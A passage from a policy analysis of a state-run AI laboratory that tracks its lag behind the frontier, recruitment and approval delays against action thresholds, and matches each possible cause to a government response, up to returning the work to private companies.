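| Measure | End of first quarter | End of fourth quarter | Level that calls for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months behind the best private or foreign model | 1 | 5 | 4 or more |
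| Offers accepted by people who also had a company offer | 55% | 30% | Below 40% |
| Departures among the 50 named researchers, running total | 2 | 9 | 8 or more in a year |
| Median days to clear a hire | 60 | 150 | Over 120 |
| Utilization in large runs | 38% | 37% | Below 30% |
| Median days from decision to started run | 4 | 13 | Over 8 |

Over nine months, the laboratory's lag grew by four months, so it made five months of progress, or 56% of the pace at the frontier. If this continued, it would be seven months behind after another four and a half months. Measurement error probably does not explain the change. If each reading could be wrong by 2.4 months, the difference between two independent readings could be wrong by about 3.4 months, which is less than the four-month increase.

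Utilization has barely changed, so the engineers can evidently still train models, but the time before a run starts has more than tripled. Suppose the logs show that nine of the 13 days before a run are spent waiting for officials to approve the experiment. A new contractor would have to wait for the same officials, so the government should first let the laboratory start experiments below a certain cost without approval. If the contract or the department's rules prevented that, the government would have a good reason to change the laboratory's legal form, perhaps to a government corporation with its own board.

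The recruitment figures are harder to interpret. If most people who turned down offers went to companies for more money, the Energy Secretary could approve higher pay for the hardest posts. If they mostly disliked the secrecy or the wait for clearance, higher pay would achieve little, and the government would do better to classify less of the work.

Other readings would call for different responses:

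| Reading | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Few candidates accept, and most who refuse cite money | Pay limits | Raise the pay that the government will reimburse |
| Utilization falls to 25% and many chips sit idle, although officials approve runs within a day | The contractor's management | Replace the managers and, if that fails, the contractor |
| Runs wait for officials, or chips arrive late because Congress has not voted the money | The government's own rules | Change the contract or the legal form |
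| The lag exceeds seven months in two successive quarters and is still growing six months after these changes | State control itself, or a problem that the government cannot fix in time | Return the work to companies |

The last response should need the most evidence, because it would be difficult to reverse and one disappointing model proves little, since private companies produce those too. But the government could not wait long. After two years the original company might have few of its staff or customers left, so the government would probably have to sell the models and code to a rival, and under a monopoly there would be no rival to buy them.

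Congress would also have to decide before the takeover how far behind is too far. A government that wanted the laboratory mainly for secret military work might accept a lag of a year. If the government waited until after the takeover to choose the limit, the officials responsible for the laboratory would have a strong incentive to set it just above the latest measured lag.
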